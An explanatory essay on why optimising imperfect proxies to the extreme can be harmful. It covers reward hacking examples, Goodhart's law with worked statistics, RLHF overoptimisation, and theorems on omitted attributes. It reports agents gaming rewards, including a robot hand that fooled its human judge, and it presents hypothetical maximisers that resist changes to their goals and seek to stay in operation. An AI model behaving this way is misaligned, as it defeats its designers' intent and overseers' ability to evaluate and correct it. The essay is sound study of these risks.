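# Whether it is dangerous to make machines pursue their goals to perfection

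## What it means for a machine to pursue a goal to perfection

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence might cause harm and how to prevent it, have long worried about machines that do exactly what their designers told them to do. Such a machine pursues its stated goal as fully as it can, with no set point at which to stop. But the stated goal never quite matches what the designers wanted, and the further the machine goes, the more harm the mismatch may do. Versions of this argument date back to 1960, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers. People still disagree about how much it applies to the systems companies train today.

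### A boat race

The standard small example comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent (a program that chooses actions) that learned to play the game by reinforcement learning. In this method, the program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Here the reward was the game's score, which increases when a player hits targets along the route but not when they progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it still scored about 20 percent more than human players.

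The score was the agent's *objective*, the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. Designers may write the objective themselves or have a machine learn it. Finishing the race quickly was the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone could write it down. A *proxy* is an objective that stands in for the intended goal but only partly agrees with it. The score was a tolerable proxy for human players, since nearly all of them try to finish the course and pick up points on the way. Researchers call what the agent did *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Laidlaw (2025) opened *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the same boat and admitted that people mostly know reward hacking when they see it.

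### Maximisers and optimisation pressure

A game score is a special case of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent's preferences amount to wanting a higher expected utility. Expected utility is calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that utility is the number of paperclips made, and that an agent can choose between two machines. One makes 10 paperclips for certain. The other has an even chance of making 30 or none, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. A *maximiser*, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility, chooses the second machine. A *satisficer*, which accepts any option whose expected utility passes a set threshold, could choose either machine if the threshold were 8.

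Real systems seldom compare every option, so how fully they pursue a goal is a matter of degree. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process shifts results towards high scores on the objective, compared with what would have happened without the process. A teacher who keeps the best of ten thousand essays applies far more pressure than one who keeps the better of two.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use "optimization power" to mean a machine's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, in many kinds of environment. They prefer this term to "intelligence" because people tend to associate intelligence with other good qualities, such as honesty and modesty, and a machine that is very good at reaching its goals need not have either.

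### Objectives learned from people

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Developers of language models now rely heavily on a version of that idea, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert traces the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to problems that are hard to specify, since people often cannot put their preferences into words. They can usually say, though, which of two answers they like better.

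A *reward model* turns those choices into an objective. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers have a language model write several responses to the same prompt and ask people to compare them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers had people rank four to nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Developers usually fit the network with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. If two responses have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). A one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the choices people made. The reward model then scores new responses in place of people,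 and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

The learned score is still a proxy, and so are the judgements behind it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements to grasp an object. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging.

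To keep the language model from drifting too far in search of a high score, developers need a measure of how far it has moved. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and a language model is such a distribution, since it gives every possible response a probability. Write P for the new model's probabilities and Q for the old one's. Then

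KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all responses x. In words: take the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the new model gives. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. Suppose the old model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If training moves it to 90 percent "yes", the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If it moves to "yes" every time, the divergence is exactly 1 bit. A model that began with 1,024 equally likely responses and settled on one of them has moved 10 bits. None of this tells us whether the responses got better.

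In training, the divergence is used as a penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracts β × KL from the reward, where β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. In 2022, an OpenAI team applied a similar penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit *overoptimisation* of the reward model. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where results on the intended goal stop improving and start to get worse.

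### Wiener, Minsky and the paperclips

The worry is much older than reward models. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), worried most about speed. A machine may finish acting before its operators understand what it is doing, which is too late for them to switch it off. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." His gravest example was a learning machine that practises on war games and then controls real weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine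 may take actions that count as a win under those rules but destroy the country.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984) that people would stop writing step-by-step programs and would instead express their intentions to programs that worked out the details. He thought this dangerous because the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may learn too late that the servant misread the goal. He also thought that people's goals are themselves ambiguous, although people like to believe that they know what they want and merely struggle to express it.

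The best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom first used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, since a highly intelligent machine could have a completely arbitrary goal and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he used it to illustrate an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He also described a subtler failure, a world that looks desirable in advance but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

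Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the risks of AI, has since drawn a different lesson from the paperclip example. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of these debates take place, he meant a machine whose designers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Such a machine would pursue the wrong goal even if its instructions were faultless.

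### What counts as perfection

A paperclip maximiser pursues its goal to perfection in the most obvious sense, by trying to make as many paperclips as possible. But a machine with a modest target can also pursue it to perfection. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It is then pursuing complete certainty that it has met the target, while the number of paperclips stays at 32.

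Instructions can also be perfect, in the sense that they state everything that is wanted and leave no gap between the objective and the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily such gaps arise, even in a task with toy bricks. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to miss one of these requirements. Most real tasks have far more of them, and if Minsky was right about human goals, some do not exist until somebody has to decide them. The argument that machines pursuing goals to perfection are dangerous assumes both that the instructions are incomplete and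 that the machine follows them very thoroughly, whether it pursues quantity or certainty.

"Without limit" is equally ambiguous. A utility function is *bounded* if it has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed, and *unbounded* if some further outcome could always score higher. The difference can change what a maximiser does. Suppose that, in the example of the two paperclip machines, utility counts paperclips only up to 12. The reliable machine is still worth 10, but the gamble is now worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the maximiser chooses the reliable machine.

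A goal can have a maximum score and still have no end date. A machine told to keep a room at 20 degrees can do so perfectly at every moment, but its task never ends. The goal of earning as much as possible by Friday has an end date but no maximum score. Calculating the digits of pi indefinitely, one of the goals Bostrom mentions, has no end date.

A stopping rule is part of the process that pursues the goal, not part of the goal itself. It halts the process when some condition holds, such as a spent budget or a thousandth attempt. Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Warehouse space and demand were both limited, but the program had no rule to stop the machinery when it reached either limit.

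### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument comes down to four claims.

1. The stated goal differs from the intended one. Designers leave things out or weigh them wrongly, or they measure something nearby because it is easier to measure. An objective learned from human judgements can carry over the judges' mistakes and add its own.

2. Stronger optimisation makes the difference matter. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The general idea often goes by the name of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

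3. Nothing in the goal tells the system to stop. People get tired, lose interest or decide that they have enough. Muehlhauser and Helm see no reason to expect a machine that maximises paperclips to feel at some point that it has made enough of them and turn to something else. Even a target of 32 leaves room for more checking.

4. Capable systems really are driven by such goals, and they can reach extreme outcomes. Bostrom argues that very capable agents with widely different final goals would often have reason to acquire resources and to stay in operation, because these help with almost anything. Such aims are *instrumental goals*. The machine in this argument is a particular kind of agent: Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future system with a utility function over states of the world, and expressly set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their own day.

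If all four claims hold, a capable enough machine that pursues its goal to perfection will eventually sacrifice things its designers care about. The boat in the lagoon fits much of this description, since its score was a poor stand-in for the race and gave it no reason to leave, but it could only drive a boat in a video game.

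## How a measure and its purpose come apart under selection

Part of the worry about pursuing goals to perfection is statistical. If a proxy only roughly tracks the intended goal, selecting harder for the proxy may stop serving the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The remark doesn't specify how the collapse happens or how bad it gets. Mathematicians have since worked out a number of cases, with very different results. In some, selecting harder for the proxy always helps. In others, it helps at first but the gains are later lost, and in a few the outcome is far worse than choosing at random.

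### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error in the measure. Selecting for high scores also selects for whatever else raises them. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four variants, illustrates this with height and basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error to select for.

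*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the proxy working. Near the ground, wind speed has a regular relationship with height. Someone who used measurements from low masts to pick the windiest altitude would go wrong above the atmospheric boundary layer, where that relationship changes. The same failure can happen even if the underlying relationship stays the same, when the learned rule was a simplification. For example, a straight line may fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch but badly further out.

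*Causal* failure requires someone to act on the proxy, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds need only selection. A school that admits the pupils with the highest exam marks gets pupils who have learned more, but a teacher who raises marks by altering them produces no extra learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for language models. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

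*Adversarial* failure involves somebody else with different aims. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not test this variant, because its models were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and it warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

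### When harder selection still pays

Regressional failure is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose each option has a true value V, which is how well it serves the intended goal, and a proxy score M = V + E, where E is an error independent of V. Let V and E each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

An option that scores m then has an expected true value of m/2, because the two parts that add up to m have the same distribution and so each supplies half on average. Moving from an option that scores 2 to one that scores 6 raises the score by 4 and the expected true value by 2. Harder selection continues to raise the expected true value at half the rate of the score, however high the score gets.

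The same holds for groups. If we keep the top 1 percent by score, their average score is about 3.8 and their average true value is about 1.9. Selecting directly on true value would have given an average of about 2.67. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) gives the general formula for normal distributions: the gain in true value equals the gain from selecting the same fraction directly on true value, multiplied by the correlation between score and true value. Here the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the gain is 0.71 × 2.67, or about 1.9.

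Lu and Smits also prove, without assuming anything about the distributions, that shrinking the error never lowers the average true value of the selected group if the fraction selected stays fixed. This result does not hold in general if the pass mark stays fixed and the number selected varies. With independent normal errors, when a perfect test would pass more than about 80 percent of candidates, adding a little noise raises the average quality of those who pass, because many candidates just above the pass mark now fail. The noise also causes more mistakes overall.

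Anyone who knows how large the errors are can use Bayes' rule to correct for regressional error, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. In the example above, the correction is to halve every score. That gives an accurate forecast but doesn't change the ranking of options, so the choice stays the same. The correction matters more when some options have noisier scores than others. If the error has standard deviation s, an option that scores m has an expected true value of m/(1 + s²). An option that scores 3 with s = 0.5 is therefore a better bet than one that scores 4 with s = 1, because their expected true values are 2.4 and 2.

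Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because doing so requires extrapolating from data that provide little information about the region selection is moving toward.

### When harder selection backfires

Now suppose the true values stay the same, but the error is 0 for 999 options in 1,000 and 100 for the remaining one, as if a sensor occasionally stuck at the top of its scale. This proxy is exactly right for nearly every option, far more often than the noisy one.

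| Options kept, by score | Normal error: average score | Normal error: average true value | Rare large error: average score | Rare large error: average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 101.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose that about 100 of 100,000 options have faulty scores. Their true values are distributed like those of the other options, so they average 0. If we keep the 1,000 options with the highest scores, we get those 100 and the 900 best of the rest, whose true values average 2.7. The average for the whole group is 0.9 × 2.7, or about 2.4. If we keep only the top 100, the average falls to about 0, because we get only the faulty options. Each of them scores above 90, while even the best of the others scores only 4 or 5.

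Tightening the cutoff improves the genuine options that remain, but it also increases the share of faulty ones. The overall average starts to fall when the second effect outweighs the first. Going from the top 10 percent to the top 1 percent raises the average of the genuine options from 1.8 to 2.7 and the faulty share from 1 percent to 10 percent, so the overall average still rises. Going on to the top 0.2 percent raises the genuine average to 3.4, but half the group is then faulty and the overall average drops to 1.7. The decline can't be detected from the score alone, because the score rises throughout.

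More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the average true value climbs back to 1.8 in the top 0.01 percent. Every remaining option has the same error of 100, so the scores again rank them by true value. The fall was temporary because the error had a maximum. It would last only if there were always larger errors to find.

### Heavy and light tails

The *tail* of a distribution, the part far from the middle, determines how often very large values occur. The normal distribution has a light tail, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. A power law has a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks only as a fixed power of x. If that chance is 1/x², 64 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5, and a quarter of the values above any level are above twice that level.

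Whether an extreme score reflects a good option or a large error depends on the tails of the two distributions. Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of a true value and an error, both standard normal. A split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 0 and 10, so a high score almost always means a good option with some error in its favor. Suppose instead that both have a density proportional to 1/x⁴ for values above 1. Then a split of 1 and 9 is about 60 times as likely as an even one. In this case one part supplies nearly all of the score, and if the error has the heavier tail, that part is usually the error.

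El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved theorems about this by studying the correlation between score and true value among the highest scorers. They called Goodhart's law weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, changed the definitions to depend mainly on true value itself, which is what matters here. In their *benign* regime, the correlation fades among top scorers, but expected true value still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* regime, expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the *strong* regime it approaches the minimum. In a fourth case, there is no Goodhart effect and the score stays informative throughout.

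The example with normal errors is benign, which shows that a vanishing correlation between score and true value is poor evidence of harm. Among options that score above a high cutoff m, the correlation is roughly √2/m, or only 0.14 at a cutoff of 10. Yet the average true value of those options is above 5. The correlation fades because their scores all lie just above the cutoff, and such small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in true value.

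If the error has a heavier tail than that, gains can stop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors. If the errors average 0.1, the mean true value of the selected options is 0.90 once the cutoff reaches 1, and raising the cutoff further doesn't increase it. This is because an exponential error that has passed any given size always has the same chance of exceeding it by another unit, so raising the cutoff above 1 removes the same proportion of good and bad options.

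With a power-law error, the average true value of the selected options rises as the cutoff rises, then falls back to 0.5, the same as random choice. While it is falling, the better options among those selected have lower scores on average. Suppose the error's density falls off as the fifth power. Errors that exceed x then average 4x/3, so the average overshoot grows with x. With a cutoff of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 13.3 on average. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those that pass score 13 on average.

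When both true value and error follow power laws, the correlation between the proxy and true value among top scorers depends on which has the heavier tail. The correlation approaches 1 if true value does, making the proxy excellent where selection is strongest, and turns negative if error does.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reached a more general result for *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If true values have an upper limit and the reward model's error is independent of them, the tail of the error distribution determines what happens as N grows, however the true values are distributed. With normal errors, the expected true value of the chosen response rises to the limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavier tails,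 it falls back to that of an average response.

How much selection is safe depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can start to backfire once the fraction kept drops below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors with a correlation of 0.99, they estimate that the score stays usefully informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

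### When the error depends on the true value

In every case so far, selecting by the proxy has at worst matched picking at random, because the proxy's errors were independent of true value. Under that condition, a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cutoff, so the options that pass cannot be worse on average than the original set. A proxy can do worse than random choice only if its errors depend on true value.

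This can happen without heavy tails. Suppose half the options are worth 1 and their scores have normal errors with standard deviation 1, while the other half are worth −1 and their errors have standard deviation 2. Among options scoring above 1, good ones outnumber bad ones by about three to one. Above 3, the two are equally common, because each needs an error of at least two standard deviations. Above 6, bad options outnumber good ones by about 800 to 1, because a good option needs an error of at least five standard deviations and a bad one needs only three and a half. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal but vary in size, extreme selection settles on whichever true value has the noisiest scores. In one of their simulations where selection backfired, the proxy still ranked options with 83 percent accuracy.

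The true value in that example cannot fall below −1, because no option is worth less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which true values run from 0 downwards without limit, and each further unit of badness makes an option rarer by a factor of about 2.7. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, so a designer would not notice a problem from either statistic. But the error's tail gets heavier as options get worse. Leaving constant factors aside, the chance of an error larger than m is about 1/m⁴ for an option worth 0 and 1/m^3.1 for an option worth −9. Options worth −9 are some 8,000 times rarer than options worth 0, but among the options that pass a cutoff of a million, they outnumber them by about 30 to 1. At higher cutoffs, still worse options become the most common, and the expected true value falls without bound.

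This collapse requires a goal with no lower limit and errors whose tails keep getting heavier as true value falls. Normal distributions can also give an endless fall, but only if the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which even a modest test should expose. With normal distributions, the expected true value at a high cutoff m is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The earlier example, with a = b = 1 and c = 0, gives m/2, while a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 gives −m/4.

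When the error depends on the true value, a lighter-tailed error can be worse, contrary to the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a case in which true values are never negative and average 1, and large errors occur mostly when the true value is small. Selection drives the true value towards its minimum of 0, which puts the case in their strong regime. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, because only options of very low value can then produce very large errors. Options scoring above 20 have an average true value of about 0.011 if the error's density falls off with exponent 2.5, and about 0.0025 if the exponent is 3.

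### How far the theorems reach

These results cover particular families of distributions, chosen largely because their integrals can be solved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list the small number of settings they analysed as a limitation. For log-normal errors, whose logarithm is normally distributed, they had only numerical calculations. These suggested that true value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they doubted that the numbers were reliable. The theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that true value eventually returns to the average when errors are log-normal, so any second rise would be temporary.

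Another limitation is that the theorems describe selection from a fixed pool. Any proxy equals the true value plus some error by definition, but the theorems assume that the error behaves the same way before and after selection begins. A bounty on cobras violates this assumption because it leads people to farm cobras. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar case, a recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever they have been shown. The measure used to compare algorithms underestimated that drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest measured score achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best available one achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice, and their scoring formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single near-exact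 match, which makes extreme scores likely from the outset.

The theorems also describe what happens as selection increases without limit, whereas real selection is finite. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates and errors drawn from Student-t distributions, which all have heavy tails, some heavier than others. With the heaviest tails, true value began to fall well before 512 candidates. With the lightest, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. When errors are heavy-tailed, the downturn may therefore come only after more selection than anyone will apply.

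This makes the dangerous cases hard to rule out by testing, and testing a finite sample can't prove that harder selection will stay safe. In the example with the rare error of 100, a designer who checks 100 random options against their true values has a 90 percent chance of finding no errors. The designer would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Gui and colleagues prove that the top fraction δ of the scores has almost no influence on the result until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ, so a trial with 100 candidates reveals very little about a fault that affects one option in 10,000.

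The limited evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, though they warned that future models might differ. Gui and colleagues found failures at the top of the score range only in code generation.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic and argue for a fixed limit on optimisation. They think the strong regime is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the gap between a proxy and its goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It follows from the mathematics that nobody can locate the breaking point, but not that the strong regime is the default, since none of the theorems shows which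 distribution a real proxy is likely to have. The favourable conditions are also not that narrow, as Gui and colleagues show that a class of light-tailed errors, including normal and Laplace errors, never causes a downturn, whatever the spread of true values.

But that guarantee requires errors to be independent of how good an option is, and on this point the pessimists have the better case. When selection is strong, the errors large enough to make an option win often come from the same behaviour that makes it bad. The robot hand, for example, fooled its judge by hovering in front of the camera instead of grasping the object.

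## What happens to the things a goal leaves out or weighs wrongly

A proxy can measure everything it includes without error and still do harm because of something it leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

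Suppose a program plans a van's deliveries to maximise the number of parcels delivered each day. Its objective leaves out noise, engine wear and the safety of pedestrians. Driving faster always delivers a few more parcels, so the highest-scoring plan has the van at top speed all day. The objective also leaves out the van's colour, but changing it wouldn't deliver more parcels, so the plan needn't change it. A variable left out of the objective goes to an extreme when pushing it in one direction keeps raising the score, even slightly.

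Some objectives create much less of this pressure than others. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods make 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry would yield 10,000, and taking over the world would yield 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises widgets does best by taking over the world, but one that has to make 15 could use the efficient methods and leave nearly everything else alone. (The post goes on to argue that even a target of 15 may be unsafe if the world is unpredictable.)

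Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty can restrain an optimiser. For example, a program that doesn't know the roads may plan for lower speeds because a crash would mean fewer deliveries. But this caution is meant to protect the parcels, and it protects pedestrians only to the extent that hitting them would delay the van.

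### Options nobody thought of

Designers can also overlook an entire course of action. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* breaks this mistake into three steps. A programmer works out which of the options that come to mind would score highest on a proposed objective. That option looks good, so the programmer concludes that a machine with this objective would do good things. But the machine searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher and is much worse. For instance, a programmer who rewards smiles may expect the machine to make people happy, when it could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces.

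Yudkowsky's other example comes from a 2009 conference, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximise how much better it gets at compressing what it senses. Data are easier to compress once we understand the pattern behind them, so Schmidhuber expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could earn more reward by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted strings would look random and impossible to compress until the machine received the key, when it could compress them to almost nothing. The machine could repeat this indefinitely and get a large reward each time, without learning anything about the universe.

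According to Yudkowsky, people may miss such options because they look for plans that are both normal and good. He also warns that testing may not help, since a machine under development often has fewer options than it will have later. Forbidding the bad option may not help either, because the machine's next-best option is often a close variant.

In the boat race, the machine found an unforeseen way to maximize its score in the lagoon, and this did no harm. To learn when harm is unavoidable, we need a model of what a machine gives up as its score rises.

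### A budget shared between attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a goal leaves out. It describes a state of the world as a list of L attributes, each of which people would like more of. The robot's goal, called a proxy, covers only J of them (J < L) and rises with each attribute it covers. All L attributes draw on a shared budget, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a floor, its lowest possible value. The model assumes that the robot, however it works, eventually raises the proxy as high as the budget allows, or without end if there is no maximum.

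Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If some omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed part of the budget to raise an attribute the proxy covers. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, this need not be bad. Suppose people value a unit of a at 2 and a unit of b at 1, and a + b cannot exceed 10. Then they want the whole budget moved to a, even though the proxy ignores b.

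The outcome is different if people need some of both. Suppose their utility is ln a + ln b, where a + b = 10, and the robot's proxy is a.

| a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

Starting from a = 1, the robot raises utility until a reaches 5. By a = 9, utility is back where it started. After that, the proxy hardly rises, but utility drops by another 2.3 each time b shrinks to a tenth of its size. At a = 9.9, a unit of b is worth about 99 times as much to people as a unit of a, but the robot still gives up one unit of b for each unit of a. As the proxy rises through its last 1 percent, utility falls without limit.

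Their second theorem gives the general conditions for this. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is *compact*, which here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, optimisation ends at or below that level, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact at some level, there is an incomplete proxy whose optimisation does not have to end badly.

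Both conditions matter. If b in the example could not fall below 1, the robot would stop at a = 9, leaving utility at 2.2, its starting value. If utility were instead a + b, without the logarithms, and either attribute could go below zero, a robot that pushed a to 1,010 and b to −1,000 would leave utility at 10. People in this case accept a gain in one attribute as compensation for an equal loss in the other, however large.

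Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler sufficient test for compactness. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the share of the budget that the increase uses up. When utility and the budget are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, compactness follows if sensitivity never rises as people get more of the attribute and eventually shrinks to nothing, and if the amount of the budget each unit uses never falls towards zero. Most things people value probably have diminishing returns of this kind.

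The harm is much smaller in the paper's own example, a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. If revenue and quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, utility is 17.6. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Users end up worse off than they would have been without the system, but not catastrophically. Utility stops falling there because the attributes are squared, so a negative value also counts toward the limit, and pushing diversity or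 well-being below zero would not raise the proxy. Strictly speaking, this violates the theorem's assumption that reducing an attribute always frees resources.

That assumption excludes many ordinary cases. A factory run only to maximize output still needs workers who are well enough to work. Its best plan keeps their health at whatever level produces the most, which may be lower than the workers would like but is well above the minimum. The theorem therefore applies best to omitted things that the machine doesn't need, and these could include people's health if machines eventually stop needing people.

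Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, in which case a suitable proxy can only improve matters. This is hard with attributes that nobody has listed, and it can block all progress. In the two-attribute example, the budget is already used up, so a robot that may not change b cannot raise a either. The other solution is to keep changing the proxy. People could tell the robot to raise a while a has the higher sensitivity and stop it at a = 5, where the two sensitivities are equal. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their corrections. If it might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

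### Values that are nearly right

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy ignores at least one attribute completely. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that even a machine whose values match ours almost everywhere could be dangerous, because human value is fragile. Optimising the world for a slightly altered version of it may produce a result worth almost nothing by the original standard. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study which tests of similarity to human values would let a disastrous set of values through if researchers trained a machine until it passed the test and then let it optimise the world.

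Their *optimiser* is anything that takes a target and a level of power and makes some states of the world more likely than others. It has to meet four conditions:

1. At zero power, it changes nothing.
2. More power never lowers the expected score on the target.
3. As power grows without limit, the chance of a state that scores close to the maximum approaches 1.
4. The expected score also approaches the maximum.

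One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*. It multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score and k is the power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

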